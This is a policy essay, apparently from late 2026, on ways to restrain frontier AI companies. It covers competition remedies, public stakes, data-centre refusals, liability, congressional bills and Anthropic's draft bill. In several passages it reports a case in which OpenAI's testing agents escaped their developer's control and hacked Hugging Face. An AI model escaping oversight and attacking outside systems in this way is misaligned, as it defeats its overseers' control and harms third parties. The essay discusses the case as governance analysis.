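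A rule requiring equal terms is harder to enforce than separation. When chips are scarce, a cloud company has to make some customers wait, and an official would need to know a great deal to tell favouritism from ordinary scheduling. The rule would also need a safety exception so that a developer can cut off a customer that uses its model for hacking, and companies would try to use that exception against competitors.

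### Public computing and public models

Public computing is meant to let people build AI without relying on a company, but this has proved difficult in the United States. In 2021 a government commission warned that consolidation in the AI industry threatened the country's competitiveness, and it proposed a National AI Research Resource for universities and small companies. The companies it was meant to counterbalance owned the best computers, so the pilot that began in January 2024 depended partly on their donations. Nvidia offered $24 million of computing, OpenAI offered $1 million of credits, and Amazon supported at least 20 projects.

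More than 300 researchers had received resources by early 2025, and AI Now accepts that this was valuable. But it objects that a public project to build bigger models will usually send public money back to the same companies. It would rather fund other kinds of research and ask first whether a problem needs AI.

States have their own plans. New York's Empire AI has more than $400 million of public and private money for seven research institutions. California's SB 53 set up a group to design CalCompute, a public computing cluster, and asked the group to report by January 2027. According to AI Now, a large 100-megawatt data centre costs up to $1.4 billion, and at that price all of Empire AI's money would pay for less than a third of one.

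Two Swiss universities and Switzerland's national supercomputing centre released a public model, Apertus, in September 2025, along with its training data and code. They didn't use web pages whose owners had asked them not to. Apertus is useful to researchers and to organisations that need to know what is in a model, but it can't do the work that companies pay frontier developers for. Public models at this scale therefore give some people an alternative but take few customers from those developers.

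### Public stakes and wealth funds

A government could also let the companies grow and take a share of them. Alaska has put part of its oil revenue into a public fund since the 1970s and pays residents a yearly dividend. In 2021 Sam Altman suggested that large American companies give a national fund shares worth 2.5% of their market value every year, and that the fund pay every adult. OpenAI also proposed a public wealth fund in April 2026.

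Anthropic was worth $1.75 trillion when it went public. At that value, giving the fund 2.5% of the company's shares each year would transfer about $44 billion a year, or roughly $160 for each American adult. If the fund kept the shares, it would own about 22% of the company after ten years. This would give the public a growing claim on AI companies' profits and, unlike a tax on automation, wouldn't require identifying which jobs AI had replaced.

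Owning shares does not always give the owner power, however. The US government took a stake of almost 10% in the chipmaker Intel in August 2025, but it has no seat on the board and agreed to vote with the directors on most matters. A fund on those terms would spread the profits but leave the same people making all the decisions. If the fund could vote independently, whoever controls the government would have a say in what the most widely used chatbots tell people, and many of AI Now's supporters would probably like that even less.

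A stake also gives the government a reason to want high profits. Like the OpenAI Foundation, it would profit from the success of a company it supervised. If pensions or dividends depended on the fund, delaying a dangerous model by six months would cost voters money.

### Refusing data centres

Local governments can already restrain AI companies without passing any law about AI. In much of the United States, a county board can refuse planning permission for a data centre, or a utility commission can refuse it a grid connection. AI Now recommends stopping large new projects until rules protect residents, or at least ending their tax breaks. It cites two counties near Atlanta that paused new projects and a Virginia county that rejected a data centre campus with its own gas power plant.

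Voters went much further on 3 November 2026. CNBC counted 41 local ballot measures in ten states to restrict data centres, and voters sided against data centres in nearly all of them, Political Wire reported. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B. Opponents mentioned electricity bills, water and air pollution. Few other campaigns about AI have united people from both parties so easily.

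AI Now blames data centres for a 37% rise in Georgia's electricity bills in under two years, but customers there were also paying for two nuclear reactors that had gone billions of dollars over budget. The worry about future bills is better founded, because a utility may build power lines for a data centre whose contract commits it to pay for only about two years. If the data centre closes, other customers are left with the cost.

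If one town refuses a company, the company can try another town or country. Forty refusals could still slow the industry if places with spare electricity also began refusing. But they might also strengthen the companies that AI Now wants to weaken. AI Now itself says that the owners of existing clouds benefit when computing power is scarce. If nobody could build another data centre, Amazon, Google and Microsoft would keep theirs and could charge more for their use, while new competitors couldn't build their own.

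Setting conditions on data centres may do more good than refusing them, because companies in a hurry will accept a lot to avoid a year's delay. Oregon passed a law in 2025 that puts large data centres in their own category of electricity customer, so that they pay the costs they cause. Towns could also demand public reports on water and energy use.

### Would more competitors race harder?

Many people who worry about catastrophic accidents dislike this whole programme. They fear that breaking up the largest companies would produce more developers, each with less time for safety.

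*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models several teams competing to build a powerful AI. Each team's score is its ability minus the effort it puts into safety. The highest score wins, and the winner's safety effort is also the chance of avoiding disaster. A team with an ability of 0.7 that puts 0.3 into safety scores 0.4. A team with an ability of 0.5 can beat it by putting less than 0.1 into safety, but the chance of avoiding disaster then falls from 30% to under 10%. In this model, adding teams can increase the danger, especially when taking risks matters more than skill.

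Fifty developers would also be harder for a regulator to watch than six. If one of the fifty lets people download a dangerous model, nobody can recall the copies.

Supporters of competition law reply that the few existing AI companies are already racing. OpenAI's founders were trying to get ahead of Google, and people who left OpenAI founded Anthropic. Sarah Myers West of AI Now told Al Jazeera in September 2026 that an unregulated "race to the bottom" was happening "right here and now." The reply is partly right, but a race among six companies can still get worse.

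A better argument concerns dependence on a few AI models. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled Windows computers in hospitals, airports and banks around the world. If most of the economy ran on two or three models, one flaw could do similar damage. A company that supplied one of those models could also be too important for a government to punish.

Khan has used Boeing as a warning about protecting national champions. Boeing bought its last large American competitor in 1997, and two crashes of its 737 MAX later killed 346 people. But the example also shows that competition doesn't guarantee safety, because Boeing hurried the MAX into production after its European competitor, Airbus, began winning orders with a more efficient plane. The regulator had also left much of the checking of the plane to Boeing.

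The danger of a faster race also depends on which remedy a government chooses:

| Remedy | Would it add competitors at the frontier? |
|---|---|
| Blocking mergers and similar deals | Yes, if the start-ups can survive alone |
| Separating clouds from models | Perhaps; it would help independents but cut off Google DeepMind's funding |
| Equal terms for all customers | Yes, because more developers could get chips |
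| Public computing | Not on the present budgets |
| Public stakes | No |
| Refusing data centres | No, and it could slow everyone down |

Separating cloud companies from AI developers might make supervision easier. Every frontier developer needs an enormous number of chips, so a few independent cloud companies could tell a regulator who was training a very large model. They would have less reason to protect a developer if they did not own one. A government that wants both competition and safety should probably let a few companies keep running the clouds, regulate them closely, and require every developer that uses them to meet the same safety standard. AI Now's proposal to make companies prove safety before release would create such a requirement, but no American agency has the power or the staff to carry it out.

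Competition law can discourage AI companies from cooperating on safety. If two developers agreed to delay their next models for six months because they feared an accident, they could still be breaking the American law against competitors conspiring to restrict output. Congress could exempt such agreements when a public agency approves them. Without the approval requirement, the largest companies could use the exemption to slow down together whenever it was profitable.

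## Which lever reaches which harm, and where do the levers conflict?

Competition law could stop two developers from agreeing to slow down for safety, so levers that make sense separately can conflict. They also reach different harms. The first table shows when each lever could be used in four cases.

| Lever | An AI agent attacks an outside company | A chatbot user dies | A developer copies a book for training | A data worker suffers psychological injury |
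|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corporate structure | Before, if directors know of the danger | Before, by delaying a release | Hardly at all | Hardly at all |
| Liability | After | After | After, through copyright damages | After |
| Data rights | No | No | Before on paper, usually after | No |
| Workers' power | Before, if staff recognise the danger | Before, if staff recognise the danger | Rarely | Before, if workers can afford to refuse |
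| Structural remedy | Indirectly | Indirectly | Indirectly | Indirectly |

The people who could act have very different powers, and the company has a different way out each time.

| Case | Who could act | What they could order or obtain | How the company could escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent attack | OpenAI Foundation's safety committee, before | Safer testing, or a halt to a release | Leave the committee uninformed |
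| Agent attack | State attorney general, after | Penalties and a court order about testing | Argue that nobody could have foreseen the attack |
| User's death | The family, after | Damages | Settle, or dispute what caused the death |
| Copied book | Author or publisher, usually after | Damages and destruction of the copies | Buy and scan a second-hand copy |
| Worker's injury | Data workers, before | Nothing, but they can refuse the work | Find a contractor elsewhere |
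| Worker's injury | The injured worker, after | Compensation | Say that the contractor was the employer |

Liability is the only lever that directly reaches all four cases, though always after the harm.

Almost everyone who could act before the harm occurs works for the company or its contractor, or sits on a board connected to it. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, argue that at most laboratories an outsider can ask, warn or publish but cannot stop anything. In their view, people have control only if they can detect a serious problem, challenge the decision and stop it in time. OpenAI's safety committee can stop a release but has little means of detecting a problem, while a data labeller can see the problem on the screen but can't stop the project.

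Rosenbacke and colleagues want every developer to publish who can halt a system, when that arrangement began, how many decisions changed after a challenge, and whether anyone has used or tested the power to halt. Zico Kolter's testimony that OpenAI's committee twice asked for a delay provides some of this information. Anthropic would have more trouble providing it for its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees can replace directors but cannot halt a test.

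This comparison slightly understates the value of structural remedies. Separating Google from its cloud business would not have helped anyone in these four cases. But such remedies could help indirectly, because courts and regulators may find it easier to punish a company that the economy can do without.

### When the people who restrain a company profit from it

The OpenAI Foundation gets richer when the company it is supposed to restrain does well. Its stake also creates a conflict between corporate structure and liability. If OpenAI lost a $20 billion lawsuit and its value fell by the same amount, the Foundation's 26% stake would lose $5.2 billion, which the Foundation might otherwise have spent on curing diseases. California's attorney general supervises the Foundation's charitable assets and is suing the company, so a big victory in court would shrink the assets he is meant to protect.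 That is no reason to drop the case, but the Foundation's stake makes it a poor ally for anyone who wants heavy damages.

Other ways of sharing the money have the same drawback. Authors who received a percentage of a developer's revenue would earn more if the developer grew faster. Anthropic has proposed giving 5% of its shares to public causes, according to Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026). Those shares would be worth about $87.5 billion at the company's value when it went public, and the recipients would have a financial reason to want the next model released without delay.

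A fixed payment gives its recipients no reason to oppose stricter rules. The authors in the Anthropic settlement receive the same amount whatever happens to the company, so they also gain nothing if it becomes ten times as valuable. The demand for a share of AI's profits and the demand to slow AI down may therefore be incompatible, even when the same people make both.

### Trading safety duties for protection from lawsuits

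Developers may accept safety duties in return for limits on their liability. This would be a good bargain in a case like the earlier liability example, where the developer expected lawsuits to cost it $80 million and skipped a $50 million precaution that would have reduced expected harm by $500 million.

Suppose a law required the precaution and abolished the developer's liability. The developer would save $30 million, and the public would avoid $500 million of expected harm. Victims would lose claims worth an expected $40 million, because a disaster could still happen. This seems good overall, though hard on the victims. But if the law required only a safety report that cost $1 million to write, the developer would save $79 million without having to take the precaution that protects the public.

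Exchanging a liability shield for a duty on developers is therefore only worthwhile if the duty is demanding. Illinois's SB 3444 offered a generous shield and required very little in return, whereas Dean Ball's plan for private certification would at least hold developers to a high standard of care. Leicht, in *Three Notes on Dean Ball's 'Private AI Governance'*, agrees with Ball's overall vision but sees limitations in the plan, including the role it gives to liability. *Liability for misuse of models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that Ball regards the arrangement as transitional. An expiry date would be sensible in any such exchange, since nobody yet knows which precautions work.

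A liability shield should also cover only the harms that the developer's duties address. Accepting rules about biological weapons, for example, does not earn a developer protection from a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide.

### How much a federal law could override

Most of the levers available in the United States rest on state law. State attorneys general supervise the OpenAI Foundation. Injured people mostly sue under state law, and SB 53 protects whistleblowers in California. The California Federation of Labor Unions called the workplace laws it won in September 2026 the first of their kind in the nation. One of them, SB 947, doesn't take effect until July 2027, so Congress could override it before then.

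Copyright is the main exception because it is already federal law, so authors have less to lose from preemption than unions or bereaved families do. Performers have more to lose than authors because the laws protecting their voices and faces are mostly state laws, such as one Tennessee passed in 2024 to stop AI imitations of singers.

The damage from a federal law overriding state AI laws would depend on its wording. If Congress overrode only state laws written specifically for AI developers, California's suit over the Hugging Face attack would probably survive, because it relies on laws that apply to every business. A law that overrode every state rule "relating to" AI would do far more damage.

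The Trump administration has also tried to restrain the states without waiting for Congress. The privacy group EPIC has contested every federal attempt since December 2025 and argues that no president or agency can erase state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). EPIC is right that a president cannot repeal a state law by order. An agency can sometimes override one, but only with power Congress has given it.

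### The bargaining in Congress

Bullis (2026) reported in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* that dozens of AI bills were competing for attention by September 2026. The most important proposals offered developers roughly the same exchange, in which they would take on new federal safety duties and face fewer state ones.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June. The 269-page bill would require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year and freeze state laws on AI development for three years, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). It would not directly cover most businesses that only use AI, as PYMNTS explained in *Draft AI Legislation Seeks to Plot a Path Around Political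 Opposition* (2026).

House Democrats rejected the draft within hours. Unions and consumer advocates also objected, and a safety group complained that the draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI," according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The critics did not all want the same thing. A bill with stronger audits might have satisfied the safety group while still freezing state laws that consumer advocates wanted to keep.

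The Senate's version would go further. Republicans Ted Cruz and John Thune have been negotiating it with Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, summarised the terms that Reuters had learned from Senate aides and others close to the talks:

- Developers of the most advanced models would owe a duty of care, meaning that they would have to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophes.
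- The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge that decision in federal court.
- The law would override state AI laws.

The senators had not published any text by mid-September and were still discussing how much power the government should have. They also disagreed about who should run the safety tests. Klobuchar insisted that developers must work with government experts to test and verify their models.

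Injured people might not be able to enforce the duty of care, even though it resembles negligence law. Under the terms in Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), the commerce secretary could demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps. If the secretary alone could enforce the duty, and the law also overrode state injury claims, victims would depend entirely on one political appointee. If the law preserved those claims, the duty might help victims, because a court could treat a breach as evidence of negligence.

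Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, raised her concerns publicly in September, and senators disagreed about how far the AI safety bill should go (Gold 2026, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*). By the end of the month, the bipartisan talks on the bill had stalled. Cruz, who chairs the committee, said it could not vote on a bill until the "lame duck" session between the November election and January (Everett and Gold 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

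In October, Cantwell published her own framework for catastrophic risks. Trahan released the draft CLAIM Act the same day, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. The act would create a broad new right to sue. In June, Trahan had backed a freeze on state laws. Trahan's two proposals are compatible, and together they would make a better bargain than the June draft alone.

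Congress had passed none of these proposals by early December. Democrats will control both chambers from January, according to Smith (2026) in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*. Smith expects the election to bring tougher oversight and possibly a federal standard, but not to end the patchwork of state laws. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Londono (2026) points out that any bill must still survive a veto from a president who prefers light regulation. Londono, who writes for the libertarian Cato Institute, thinks this should produce a modest law.

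The election has given each side a reason to hold out. Democrats can expect better terms once they run the committees, while Trump can block any bill that lacks a two-thirds majority in both chambers. If the parties do agree, they will most likely legislate on catastrophic risk, which Cruz and Klobuchar were already discussing. A law limited to that would improve the first of the four cases but would not help the family, the author or the data worker, and it could leave the family worse off if it overrode too much state law.

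### Anthropic's draft bill

In October 2026 Politico reported that Anthropic had presented lawmakers with a draft bill. According to Tech Times UK, the bill would let the government try to block a model that posed a "foreseeable, imminent risk" of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

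Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically assess developers and their models. Developers could pay the evaluators, but the payment could not depend on the result. An evaluator who found such a risk would have to tell the department within 72 hours of finishing the assessment. The department could then ask a federal judge to suspend the model. The draft would stop other federal agencies from suspending models under this framework. It would also override some state rules on public disclosure, incident reporting and outside evaluation.

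Critics called the proposal autocratic and accused technology companies of deciding how many deaths are acceptable. Their objection to the number is unfair, because SB 53 uses the same figures and any power to ban a product needs some threshold. The word "imminent" is more troubling, because a model that could help someone build a weapon next year may be very dangerous without posing an imminent risk, and someone may steal it while the government has to wait.

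The 72-hour reporting period starts only when the assessment ends, so an evaluator who discovers a serious danger on the first day of a six-week assessment could wait about 45 days before telling the government. A sensible evaluator would report the danger sooner, but the law could require it.

The reported Senate terms and Anthropic's draft differ most in who has to go to court. Under the Senate terms, the government can block a model and the company has to sue to release it, while Anthropic's draft requires the government to persuade a judge before blocking it. A court can take weeks, during which the model would be unavailable under the Senate terms but still in use under Anthropic's draft. The Senate's approach protects the public better if officials are competent and honest. Anthropic's protects companies better against officials who would ban a model for political reasons, which is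 a reasonable worry.

Neither rule would necessarily have prevented the Hugging Face attack. The agents had escaped their developer's control and were hacking, so the attack fit two of Anthropic's three scenarios. But the damage was far below $1 billion, and the models were still in testing.

### What unions, creators, safety groups and the industry want

Unions disagree about AI. Bomey (2026) reports in *Why unions are split over AI as data centers take off* that construction unions back new data centres, but other workers fear losing their jobs to AI. Mills Rodrigo (2026) finds in *Why Isn’t American Labor Leading the Fight Against AI?* that many unions see reasons to back the industry despite predictions of job losses.

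The American Federation of Teachers has moved closer to the safety groups. Its president, Randi Weingarten, said that warnings of rogue agents extinguishing humanity were "no longer the stuff of science fiction," according to VitalLaw's *AFT president says ‘AI safety must be the priority’*. A large union can reach members of Congress who have never met an AI safety researcher, though teachers have no special expertise in rogue agents.

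Creators' groups mainly want consent and payment, which the reported terms of the Senate and Anthropic drafts don't address. The groups therefore have little reason to spend effort on either draft unless the final wording threatens state laws on voices and likenesses.

Safety groups face the hardest choice. They could gain a federal power to stop a dangerous model, which no state has created, but in exchange they might lose SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the annual audits in Illinois. The federal power would be worth less under an administration that prefers light regulation, which might be unwilling to use it.

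The industry has a commercial reason to want one federal law instead of several state ones, and it may also have a better reason. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that in September 2026 the leaders of the largest laboratories said capabilities were improving too fast and none of them could slow down alone. If they mean it, they need a rule that binds all of them. But the same paper cites an estimate by The Information that Anthropic signed agreements for up to $517 billion of computing power in the eleven months to August 2026, and a company with bills that large will find it painful to delay a product, whatever its chief executive believes.

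### Regulating the company instead of the model

Some researchers have tried to combine several levers in one set of rules. A regulator can write rules for models, such as those trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, or for uses, such as hiring. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that frontier AI laws should instead cover large developers as companies. A law could identify them by, for example, their annual spending on AI research.

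A rule about the company has advantages in the case of the agent attack. It can cover how the company secures its tests, who may halt them, what staff can report and what the board must know, and it applies before a model is finished. It would also combine obligations now spread across separate laws and agreements, such as OpenAI's memorandum with California and the whistleblower protections in SB 53. SB 53 already takes this approach in part, because its heaviest duties fall only on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

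Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give a technical reason for looking beyond the model. A model's abilities depend increasingly on what people do with it after training, such as letting it work on a problem for longer, giving it tools or connecting many copies of it. For example, one technique for combining repeated attempts let a small open model, Qwen3-4B, perform about as well as larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini. A test before release can therefore miss abilities the model gains a few months later, and a threshold based on training compute can fail to cover the model at all.

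But the same evidence weakens the case for regulating only the company. If outsiders can make a model much more capable at low cost, the developer no longer controls all the danger. Goemans and colleagues accept this and list three limits to company-level rules. The rules work poorly for models that anybody can download, licences can protect established companies from new competitors, and a company can comply on paper by setting up committees that change nothing. Nine of the paper's eleven authors work at Google DeepMind, which such rules would cover, but that doesn't make these objections less valid.

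The third limit is the most serious for frontier developers. OpenAI already has a safety committee, a published framework and directors with a duty to put safety first, but its agents still escaped. A company-level law would have to require companies both to have a safety committee and to give it staff and information.

The approach also leaves out people who work for a company's contractors, such as Mophat Okinyi, who worked for OpenAI's contractor Sama. A company-level law could require developers to look after these workers, but Ball and Ramakrishnan are concerned with the risks of frontier AI, and most of their readers in government would probably see data labelling as a separate subject.

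In another version, developers would regulate themselves under supervision. Lawfare describes a self-regulatory organisation that all frontier developers would have to join. Its rules would have the force of law, and members could appeal to a supervising agency and then to a federal court. The executive branch is considering the idea. An article published by the Cato Institute cites the precedent of FINRA, the industry body that oversees American stockbrokers, as a system that can use industry expertise and keep up with the industry.

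Critics fear that the developers would control such a body, or that it would stifle them. Lawfare argues that careful governance and supervision rules can reduce both risks. I worry more about the developers taking control. FINRA oversees thousands of firms, so no single one can easily dominate it, but an AI body would have perhaps six important members, who would all know one another and fund it.

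### The "missing quadrant"

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) think AI will be transformative and will keep improving quickly, but that the pace of its effects will depend more on people and organisations than on the models' abilities. They therefore call for institutional reform, rejecting both the expectation that superintelligence will remake society and the defence of the status quo. They describe societal resilience as the most neglected defence against AI's risks.

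Resilience means making society better able to withstand an attack or accident, whoever causes it. Companies that make DNA to order can check whether a customer is ordering part of a dangerous virus. Hospitals can fix their software and practise working without it. These measures don't require critics to agree on who should sit on OpenAI's board, and they protect against AI models that no American court can recall, including those that foreign companies give away.

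The main objection to resilience is that potential victims have to pay to protect themselves from a danger that a developer created. Hugging Face could have had better defences, but it would be strange to conclude from the attack that it was the company that most needed to change. Liability could make developers pay for some of the extra protection.

The emphasis on slow adoption also fits some harms better than others. An AI system cannot replace a hospital's clerks until the hospital reorganises its work, which may take years and gives unions time to negotiate. But OpenAI's agents didn't have to wait for anyone to adopt them. Kapoor and colleagues take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, though they don't assume that this leads to superintelligence. But that research happens inside the laboratories, where better-prepared hospitals and schools make no difference,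 so their programme seems a good complement to rules on developers but a poor substitute for them.

### Do critics have to choose?

Critics of AI companies have long accused one another of wasting the public's attention. *AI Risks* (2023), an essay on security expert Bruce Schneier's website, described rival factions that promoted their own views without acknowledging others. It warned that lawmakers could miss the real consequences of regulation if they did not see the motives behind these arguments.

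*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) provides good evidence that talk of extinction does not make the public forget about jobs or discrimination. In its three survey experiments, with 10,800 participants, headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms, which worried them more to begin with.

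Critics of AI companies compete for committee time and bargaining power, though probably not much for public concern. According to Stan, Cruz cancelled a committee vote on AI safety before the August recess because he wanted to concentrate on protecting children online. Unions have limited bargaining power too, as the Hollywood writers found when their health fund needed rescuing.

Their coalitions have held together best when opposing something. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the proposed ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee had abandoned a compromise on the ban with Senator Ted Cruz, saying that it could let technology companies "exploit kids, creators, and conservatives." Children's advocates, unions, safety groups and state officials of both parties had all fought the ban. Each group had a state law it wanted to keep or pass,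 so they could oppose the ban together without giving up any of their own goals.

Writing a law together is harder, because some members of the coalition may get what they want at the expense of others. A safety group could accept losing SB 53 in exchange for strong federal power over dangerous models. A union would get little from that deal and might lose SB 947.

Congress could preserve most of the levers with a narrow law that replaces state rules on catastrophic risk with stricter federal ones and explicitly leaves injury claims, charity law, workplace laws and rights over voices and likenesses in force. Developers would still get a single safety standard, but they would get no relief from lawsuits, so some might prefer to keep the state rules.

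Opinion polls offer little help in choosing between the levers. Gallup found in 2025 that 80% of American adults wanted rules on AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, but the question did not require a choice between a safety regulator, a right to sue, payment for authors and stronger unions. A politician can cite the result in support of any of these, or of a weak federal law that overrides all state AI laws.
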